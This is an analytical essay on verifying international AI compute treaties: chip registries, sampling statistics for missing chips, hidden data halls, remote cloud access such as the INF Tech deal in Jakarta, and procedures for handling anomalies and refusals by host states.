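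Training methods that need less bandwidth also weaken a safeguard for declared halls. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips, so that the chips can be used to answer users' questions but not to join a wider training run. If training needs a hundredth of the bandwidth, the limit has to be much tighter and may interfere with permitted work.

### Counting chips from the factory

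Because small sites are so easy to hide, Scher and Thiergart would start from the plants that make advanced AI chips, of which there are fewer than 20. Hundreds or thousands of data centres are large enough to hold a worrying number of chips, but most of them do work other than AI. Such work accounted for more than 80% of the industry's power use in 2024. Inspectors who visited all these data centres would usually find no AI chips, and would have to ask for access to some sites that run classified government networks.

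Inspectors would record each chip as it left the factory, follow it to a declared hall, and later ask to see a random sample. If a state has diverted 5,000 of a million recorded chips, a random sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The state would then need a good excuse for its absence or a convincing substitute. But inspectors can sample only chips that somebody recorded.

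Millions of chips left the factory before anyone kept such a list. Scher and Thiergart propose starting with the state's declaration and inspections, then monitoring the chips. Baker and colleagues think verifiers could perhaps establish the owners and locations of many existing chips. The verifier should sample from the manufacturer's serial numbers, because the state chooses which chips to declare. Gaps will remain, such as the roughly 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to an owner.

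These gaps matter less as old chips fail and the recorded stock grows. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let the surviving old chips do more.

A state that owns chip factories is a harder case, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that many verification methods depend on secret chip production being infeasible. The state could underreport how many of its chips work. A standard silicon wafer has room for about 60 of the largest chips. If 40% of them work and the state reports 35%, 10,000 wafers would yield 30,000 unreported working chips. To catch this, inspectors would have to count the rejects as well as the finished chips, and test some of the rejects.

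The verifier could also count the high-bandwidth memory that goes into the factory. Advanced AI chips need this memory, and most of it comes from three companies in South Korea and the United States. The verifier could use their shipments to estimate the maximum number of AI chips China could make from imported memory. This check will weaken as Chinese firms make more of their own memory, and it works poorly against the United States, which has its own memory maker.

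A secret chip factory would be harder to hide than a data hall, because it needs thousands of skilled workers and lithography machines from very few suppliers. Extra production at a known factory is the more realistic danger.

### Searching for hidden halls

If some chips are left out of the count, the verifier has to look for the building that houses them. The table shows how the search methods Baker and colleagues describe might work, and how a host state could make each less effective. Some of the countermeasures come from their paper, and others follow from a state's control of its own territory.

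| Method | What might reveal a hidden hall | How a host state could blunt it |
|---|---|---|
| Following chips from factory to destruction | Nobody can produce a sampled chip | Use chips that never entered the records |
| Chips or servers that refuse to do forbidden work | Hidden chips become useless for violations | Use older or home-made chips without the lock, or break the lock |
| Whistleblower programmes | A worker reports the hall | Use a small, vetted team and watch its members |
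| Staff interviews | Accounts conflict | Coach the staff, or keep those involved off staff lists |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages or hacked files | Put the hall on a military base and restrict communications |
| Satellite and infrared images | Building work, cooling equipment or waste heat | Build underground or underwater, or inside a working factory |
| Suppliers' records and financial audits | Unexplained orders or payments | Buy through state firms and forge the accounts |
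| News reports and social media | Photographs or local gossip | Censor them, or announce a different project |
| Inspections of suspect sites | Inspectors find the chips | Delay entry, or use many small sites |

Baker and colleagues include the first five in their main layers of verification. They treat the others as supplements, because a state could evade them or because they cover too little. Satellite images, for example, could miss a 6-megawatt hall inside a car factory, because it would add little to the heat and traffic already there.

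Evading one detection method can expose the state to another. For example, few companies have built data centres underwater, so a state trying to avoid satellites might have to hire a foreign one, whose staff could report the project. Digging a large underground hall would involve many workers, who could also report it. Foreign intelligence agencies found the uranium-enrichment plant that Iran was building inside a mountain near Qom, and the American, British and French governments revealed it in 2009.

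The methods that depend on people are available soonest, and they work best against large projects. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden data hall has an independent 1% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance of exposure that year is then 63% if 100 people know and 18% if 20 do. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models, but they expect automation to reduce the number of people needed. Even without automation, a state copying known techniques might need far fewer.

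The methods are also designed to detect violations larger than the smallest ones some treaties would forbid. Baker and colleagues designed their layers to catch thousands of AI chips running for several months. But 1,000 chips could break the draft treaty's limit with a run that takes one month, and then go back to other work.

### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

Renting chips abroad gets around even a complete and accurate registry. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* recounts a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report on one such deal. Nvidia sells its chips to Aivres, a California server maker that some say is partly owned by Inspur, a Chinese company on an American blacklist. Aivres sold 32 server racks, each with 72 Blackwell chips (2,304 in total), to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million.

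Aivres had already found Indosat a customer, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. In October 2025 the servers were being installed at Indosat's site in Jakarta, where INF Tech could use them without bringing any chips to China. Lawyers considered the deal legal, and INF Tech said it did no military research and complied with American export controls.

A landmark server in Jakarta could have confirmed that all 2,304 chips were in Indonesia, and inspectors could have matched every serial number, but neither check would have shown that the user was in Shanghai.

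Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, points out that 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one. Using them could still break a strict treaty, because if each performed 10^15 operations a second, they would reach the draft treaty's limit in about five days. Tan also reports a larger deal, in which the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese cloud provider.

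Watching the network for foreign users would catch only some of this. Fortune (2025) describes another Wall Street Journal report, in which Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models in data centres there and take the models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports.

American policy has since focused less on where chips are and more on who uses them. By August 2026 an American agency was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2026) announced an interim rule on remote access through data centres in third countries. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the rule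 would restrict the kind of access that Megaspeed is suspected of selling to Chinese companies. Tan had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent chips inside the United States.

### What an address is still good for

The other parties can tell from the chips' address which government can act. Indonesian authorities could inspect the hall in Jakarta, seize the racks or cut their power, no matter who was using them. Baker and colleagues also list cyberattacks and military strikes among the ways states might enforce an agreement, and a strike would require an address. But the peaceful options depend on Indonesia's consent, and if Indonesia hadn't joined the treaty, the parties would know only which government they had to persuade.

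Shutting down the hall would stop further training there, but it wouldn't recover a model that had already been moved elsewhere. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Remote use weakens limits on a country's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Most of this comes from chips made by Chinese companies and chips abroad that Chinese users reach through the cloud. A treaty that counted only the chips on Chinese territory would miss the computing power Chinese users get from abroad.

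A rule against training by a particular company or government has the same weakness, because a chip's signed answer doesn't identify its user. The parties could instead ban training jobs above 10^24 operations in any hall, whoever ordered them. Monitors in Jakarta could apply that rule without knowing anything about INF Tech, as long as they could see the size of each job.

A customer could get around the rule by dividing a job among halls in Indonesia, Malaysia and Japan. If each hall did 4 × 10^23 operations, all three would comply, but the whole run would exceed the limit by 20%. Tan warns that renters can split their work this way and use shell companies to hide their identities. The three countries would have to pool their records of jobs and customers to detect this, and any of them could falsify its own records.

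Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations, since they should be able to spot them before an international verifier does. If a company or government failed to report a violation, the other parties could treat that as a sign of complicity.

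## What a treaty's verification assumptions must withstand

A host state can attack all five assumptions, but a treaty can still rely on those that are credible. An assumption is credible if it stays true when the host state uses everything it controls, or if the other parties would notice its failure in time to act. Negotiators will mostly have to depend on noticing failures in time, since a state can interfere with almost everything on its own territory.

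Verification must detect a violation before the state gains what the treaty was supposed to deny it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives an example from missile control. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles about five years after Russia began developing the banned missile. Five years after that, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of them, less than a fifteenth of the Soviet arsenal before the treaty, so Baker thinks the discovery probably came before Russia had a substantial advantage. Taking five years to notice 5,000 missing AI chips would be far too slow, because a state could use them to exceed the strictest proposed training limit in six days.

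The table restates the five premises as assumptions that a treaty might make.

| Assumption | Who could break it | How a breach would show | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chip outside the permitted distance can answer in time | Telecom carriers, or army engineers with a private line | Perhaps never, if the limit assumes ordinary fibre | A wider circle, based on the speed of light in a vacuum |
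| The landmark server is where surveyors left it and reports truthfully | Police, the site's operator, the firm that runs the server | Another party's landmark disagrees, or the box has a broken seal or an unexplained gap | Wide circles from landmarks abroad |
| Only the named chip can sign the answer | A state laboratory, or a chip designer under orders | Timed checks go on passing, but a stand-in fails a computing test in the rack | Evidence that something holding the key is nearby |
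| The hardware is real and nobody has swapped it since the last visit | Guards, repair crews, the site's operator | A sampled server fails its test, or a camera has lost footage | The last inspection's results, and records kept abroad |
| The declared chips are all that matter, and their location settles who uses them | Ministries, state firms, the armed forces, foreign cloud customers | A whistleblower, an intelligence report, a mismatch with factory records | Knowledge of the declared chips, and of which government to hold responsible for them |

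Physics can protect only the first assumption. The second and fourth become credible when someone independent of the host state visits often, or when each side has its own equipment on the site. The third is harder to trust, so negotiators who rely on keys have to decide how often inspectors will open the racks. The fifth can be false for years before anyone finds out.

An assumption that is credible today may not remain credible. Scher and Thiergart note that security planners picture the most capable attacker as roughly 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They suggest that if AI systems were as good as human experts, a top-priority state operation might look more like 100,000 AIs. A seal or chip that resisted the first kind of attack could fail against the second, and hardware is slow to replace. The parties would need to retest their assumptions regularly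 and agree in advance on extra inspections to carry out when one fails.

### How many chips, and for how long

The stakes determine how good a check has to be. Koopmanschap and Barten describe treaties built around a compute threshold, the quantity of computing above which a violation becomes possible. The parties can set it as a total number of operations or as a speed. If they limit the total, the verifier has time to find hidden chips before they complete that many operations, but a state breaches a speed limit as soon as it switches on enough chips.

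At the working speed used earlier for an H100, 500 hidden chips would need about 58 days to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations, and 100 would need about 289 days. Under a limit of 10^26 operations, 500 chips would need almost 16 years. Losing track of 500 chips is therefore an emergency under the draft treaty, but it would be a fairly minor problem if the limit were 10^26.

Small losses can also add up across sites. If ten sites each lost 500 chips, the state would have 5,000. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer for this, such as setting each check's threshold at half the amount that would matter overall.

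Some treaties could be violated with far fewer chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers rules against using existing AI models for forbidden research. Running a trained model takes relatively few chips, so the paper concludes that a verifier could be highly confident of compliance only if virtually all the relevant clusters were monitored.

Scher and Thiergart aim to make a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long, which sets a ratio rather than a number of chips. A state with 100,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in about 29 days. If verification left it with only 1,000 hidden chips, the same run would take almost eight years.

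A 100-fold slowdown target gives less protection against a larger state. A state with a million H100s could hide 10,000 and still be slowed a hundredfold. Those 10,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in about 289 days, and 10^24 in less than three days. A treaty would do better to set a maximum tolerable number of hidden chips and use the 100-fold target as a second test.

Better algorithms also shorten the delay over time. If the computation needed for a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a hundredfold delay disappears in a little over four years. This matters less if the parties care only about the most capable models of the day, because, as Scher and Thiergart note, whoever has the most computing power also benefits from better algorithms.

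### Sampling a site of 10,000 chips

If a host state secretly moves 500 of the 10,000 H100s at a declared site, inspectors can discover this without examining every chip. In a procedure that Baker describes in his nuclear study, inspectors name a random sample of the chip identifiers listed for the site, the operators give access to those chips, and the inspectors check that each is there.

If *m* of *N* chips are missing and the inspectors sample *n*, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is approximately

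1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)*ⁿ*.

If 500 of 10,000 chips (5%) are missing, inspectors who check a random sample of 59 have a 95% chance of detecting that at least one is gone. For the same chance, they must sample about 300 if the state has moved 100 chips, and about 1,700 if it has moved 16. The sample size depends on the share of chips missing, so 59 would also be enough for a million chips if 50,000 were missing.

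The frequency of inspections also matters. A state that moves 500 chips the day after an inspection will reach the draft treaty's limit in 58 days. Monthly inspections give the verifier only one chance to catch the move, because the second inspection comes two days too late. Fortnightly inspections give four chances. If each has an independent 95% chance of detecting the move, the state will evade all four about six times in a million.

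These figures assume that the inspectors choose chips one at a time from the whole site. In practice, each server holds eight chips, and the state would probably move about 63 whole servers. Inspectors who saved time by opening eight servers and checking all 64 chips inside would have only a 34% chance of noticing the move, so they need to open 59 different servers.

The 95% also assumes that the state can't predict which chips will be selected. If it knows the list, it leaves those chips in place and the chance of detection falls to zero. A verifier who thinks there is a 10% risk that the list has leaked should put the chance at 86%. Even without a leak, the state could avoid detection by taking all 500 chips from one fifth of the hall, then closing that fifth on the day of the check and citing a coolant spill.

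Sampling can also fail if the state has time to return the chips. With a day's notice, it can reinstall 63 servers before anyone arrives, so the inspectors' chance of finding a gap is again zero. A delay after the inspectors have named their sample is almost as bad, because the state need only return the missing chips on the list, about three on average. If it has a 90% chance of returning each one unseen, the inspectors' chance of finding a gap drops to 26%. They should therefore station people at the exits before they read out the first identifier.

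Baker also suggests that every site hold its chips for a minimum period between receiving them and sending them on, to counter the simpler excuse that a storage site had just shipped whichever chips the inspectors asked for.

Finally, suppose the verifier tests the sample remotely, with timed challenges from a landmark in the building. If the state has copied the keys of 400 of the 500 missing chips, only 100 can fail the test, and a sample of 59 has a 45% chance of including one of them. A sensible state would move only chips whose keys it had copied, so the chance would be zero even if the verifier challenged all 10,000 chips. Inspectors who gave 59 servers the multiplication test would again have a 95% chance of detecting missing chips.

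The verifier usually won't know which of these assumptions has failed. If she thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the state has a reliable way to beat the procedure, one sample has a 76% chance of exposing the missing chips. Repeating the sample every week raises that chance towards 80%, but never above it. Changing the procedure, or sending different people with different equipment, would help her more than sampling more chips each time.

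### A thousand alarms a day

Honest sites also have missing chips, so a missing chip doesn't prove cheating. If 0.5% of an honest site's chips are away for repair at any time, a sample of 59 will include at least one of them in 26% of inspections. Treating every absence as a violation would lead to a false accusation in each of those inspections.

The inspectors could require two unexplained absences before raising an alarm. An honest site would then fail about 4% of the time, but the chance of catching the state that moved 500 chips would fall to 84%. A larger sample reduces both errors. With 200 chips and a threshold of five absences, an honest site fails about 0.4% of the time and the cheating one about 99%. The host could also hand over its list of chips under repair before the inspectors name their sample, so that nobody can add a chip to the list afterwards.

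If remote checks have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, a million chips would generate 1,000 false alarms daily. If each took an hour to resolve, the verifier would need 125 inspectors working eight-hour days on nothing else. A 0.1% rate is optimistic for checks over the public internet. IAPS thought chips at their declared locations might fail a strict light-speed limit more than half the time, which would mean over 500,000 false alarms a day for a million chips.

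Automatic retesting removes most false alarms. If failures are random and independent, only about one in a million correctly located chips will fail on two consecutive days. But chips also break permanently. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 12 of a million chips would stop responding every day, and retesting would not clear those alarms.

If a state moved 500 chips at once and reported them as broken, they would stand out against the 12 that actually fail each day. Moving five a day for 100 days would be harder to notice, unless inspectors insisted on seeing every chip reported broken. That would be manageable, since they would have only 17 chips a day to check, including the 12 real failures.

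### Silence, outages and closed doors

Even after retests and sampling, some cases will have no immediate explanation. IAPS includes a chip that stops reporting its location among the suspicious signs a regulator should investigate, but warns that a vague reading may come from poor network conditions as easily as from spoofing. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, calls for agreeing beforehand on a fault rate above which suspicion begins and an investigation procedure that reliably attributes anomalies to error or malice.

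The host state should bear the burden of explanation, since it controls the building, the cables and the staff who know what happened. But the other parties shouldn't treat every silence as proof that chips have gone. According to Baker and colleagues, refusing to cooperate can be a procedural violation in itself, with its own consequences, and the other parties may also presume that it hides a substantive violation, as they may in nuclear non-proliferation. Consequences can then follow before the verifier has shown where the chips are.

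Without such a rule, a state can decline to answer. In Baker's account, the IAEA asked Syria for documents about a suspected nuclear site and got no reply. Syria also said that some suspicious material was for shielding radiotherapy rooms, but according to the shipping papers it was for filtering acid. The agency could have requested a special inspection but didn't when Israel bombed a building that news outlets suspected of housing a reactor. Baker cites the view that such inspections face a high political threshold.

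Voting rules can lower that threshold. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, an inspection would need 30 of 51 council members to vote in favour. A host state with a few powerful allies would find it easier to block an inspection under the second rule. Even the first rule does not ensure that inspections happen, since no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

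Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to ambiguous findings, starting with requests for clarification and ending with pauses and partial penalties. With deadlines added, the steps from an anomaly to an inspection might look like this:

1. Within an hour, the landmark challenges the chip again, over a second cable if there is one.
2. Within a day, the host explains the failure to a standing commission of engineers from both sides.
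3. Within three days, the host shows inspectors the chip or its remains.
4. Within a week, if it hasn't, inspectors guard the exits and take a new random sample of the whole hall.
5. Within two weeks, if doubts remain, the host switches the hall off while inspectors count every chip.

A refusal at any step would move the case straight to the last one, and refusing that step would be a violation. Deadlines must be shorter when more chips are missing. Two weeks is quick enough for 500 missing chips under the draft treaty's limit, but 5,000 would exceed that limit in six days.

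The fifth step has a precedent. After some ambiguous findings, the IAEA re-establishes a plant's whole inventory, which is slow and expensive for the plant and so gives operators a reason to keep good records. Pausing a data hall would also be expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, 10,000 idle H100s cost $480,000 a day. A rival could abuse the procedure to do economic damage, so the verifier might have to pay compensation when the count finds everything in place.

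A state could keep every incident just below the level of proof. Baker and colleagues suggest applying a penalty in part, or with some probability, so that a string of doubtful incidents still has consequences. This would sometimes punish an honest state for bad luck, and governments may find it hard to accept.

A treaty needs a separate rule for outages, because they can have excuses that nobody disputes. The United States and Russia stopped inspections under New START when the pandemic began in 2020, although the IAEA continued its inspections. The New START inspections never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. An AI treaty could keep the deadlines running during an outage and require a new count of the chips before the hall regains its normal status, whoever was at fault.

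A state can also leave a treaty openly. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two suspected nuclear-waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced it would withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision a day before the three-month notice period ended, announced its withdrawal again in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

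Requiring three months' notice to withdraw from an AI treaty would achieve little if the state could use its declared chips freely during that period. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s could do 31 times as much computation as the draft treaty allows for one training run. Monitoring would therefore have to continue until the last day of membership. After that, only controls inside the chips, such as licences that expire unless a regulator renews them, could still restrain the state. Scher and Thiergart think licences added to current chips by firmware would be very unlikely to withstand a state's attempts to bypass them.

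### What to rely on in the meantime

Most specialists accept that verification still leaves gaps. They disagree about which gaps are acceptable in a treaty, and so about which assumption the treaty should be based on.

IAPS doubts that the first two premises can be fully defended, given private fibre and captured landmarks, but still thinks remote checks are worth having. It compares them to a spam filter, which stops most junk mail even though a skilled sender can get past it. Even an adversary that doesn't fear exposure would have to build a spoofing system, keep it running and risk an occasional mistake.

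The comparison with spam filtering suits smuggling better than treaties. Spammers are numerous and mostly careless, so a filter that stops the careless ones removes most of the spam. A treaty may have only one party that matters, and that party can rehearse until it makes no mistakes. A weak check still makes cheating harder, since a state that has to run a spoofing system needs more people, any of whom might talk. But it does harm if it persuades governments to do without a strong one. IAPS itself says that treaty verification needs provable security.

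The United Nations' scientific advisers are more hopeful. Their *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes "coarse or fine" geolocation of computing resources in what can be verified today or in the near future. Coarse geolocation is much easier to defend against a host state.

Scher and Thiergart dispute the third premise. They want verification to rely on inspectors and cameras until chips can keep their keys safe from a state, and they argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. The wait could be long because replacing existing chips is expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing just 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

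Verification then depends on the fourth premise, which the host state can undermine by controlling the site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The paper also cites a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level includes short-notice visits, destructive testing of sample hardware and monitoring designed to catch active deception, which is roughly what verification against a host state would require. The scale's designers considered that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

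The labour may be affordable. At half an hour per server, four teams could test 59 servers in a day. Visiting 100 large sites every fortnight would then require about 40 teams, not counting travel. Baker roughly estimates that direct inspection costs for large-scale AI development would be similar to or lower than those states already accept for nuclear safeguards. This calculation holds only if the chips are in a limited number of large sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart want governments to concentrate them.

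To avoid depending on any single assumption, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself. They expect the three technical layers to be open to circumvention until research advances substantially, while the three that depend on people could start sooner.

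How well this works against a host state depends on how independent the layers are. The same security service that guards the data hall can watch whistleblowers and coach interviewees. Foreign intelligence is the layer furthest from the state's control, and it has a good record. Baker found that the IAEA had investigated what proved to be secret nuclear facilities in four countries, and that in three of them it learned of the sites mainly or entirely from intelligence tips.

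Adding layers of verification also can't make up for a weakness that all the layers share. Baker and colleagues note that a rational cheater will target the part of the system least likely to catch it, so the whole system's chance of detection is roughly that part's chance. If the layers together had a 99% chance of exposing chips missing from declared halls but only a 40% chance of exposing chips that were never declared, the state would cheat with undeclared chips, and the chance of catching it would be 40%.

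Cankaya disputes that better chips will eventually settle the third premise. Scher and Thiergart want work to begin early on processors and data centres that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya thinks researchers should give such processors a much lower priority, because nobody can prove that a complex chip contains no hidden function. In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own computers, and the only parts both sides must trust are simple optical ones. Network taps record evidence of what the monitored chips did, each side's machines recompute samples of the work, and the two sides compare results.

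The design is meant to check what chips do, but it could also provide evidence of where they are. If the state must account for the output of 10,000 busy chips in a hall, and all the hall's traffic passes through the taps, it can't easily remove 500 of them. Copying a chip's key to another device wouldn't help unless that device could also do the chip's work. The state would need to substitute other chips or run a hidden line out of the hall, so guards, cameras and searches remain essential. Cankaya, like Scher and Thiergart, therefore relies on the fourth premise for the near future.

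Cankaya excludes data centres that the verifier doesn't know about from the design, treating them as an important problem whose solution is more political than technical. All four positions are weakest on the fifth premise, because none of them could quickly account for the millions of chips already sold.

Trials could settle some of the factual disagreements, such as how often chips fail when no one is cheating, how long a surprise count takes and whether a skilled team can steal a chip's key without damaging the chip. Avellar and Grunewald see export controls as a chance to test the mechanisms before a broader agreement needs them. Baker reaches a similar view from nuclear history, where all the strongest inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. He recommends starting with an incomplete system whose legal powers allow governments to close the gaps quickly once they have the will. Trials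 under export controls would measure false alarms well but reveal less about deception by a government, unless one side hired a team to play the host state and gave it control of the cables, guards and building access.
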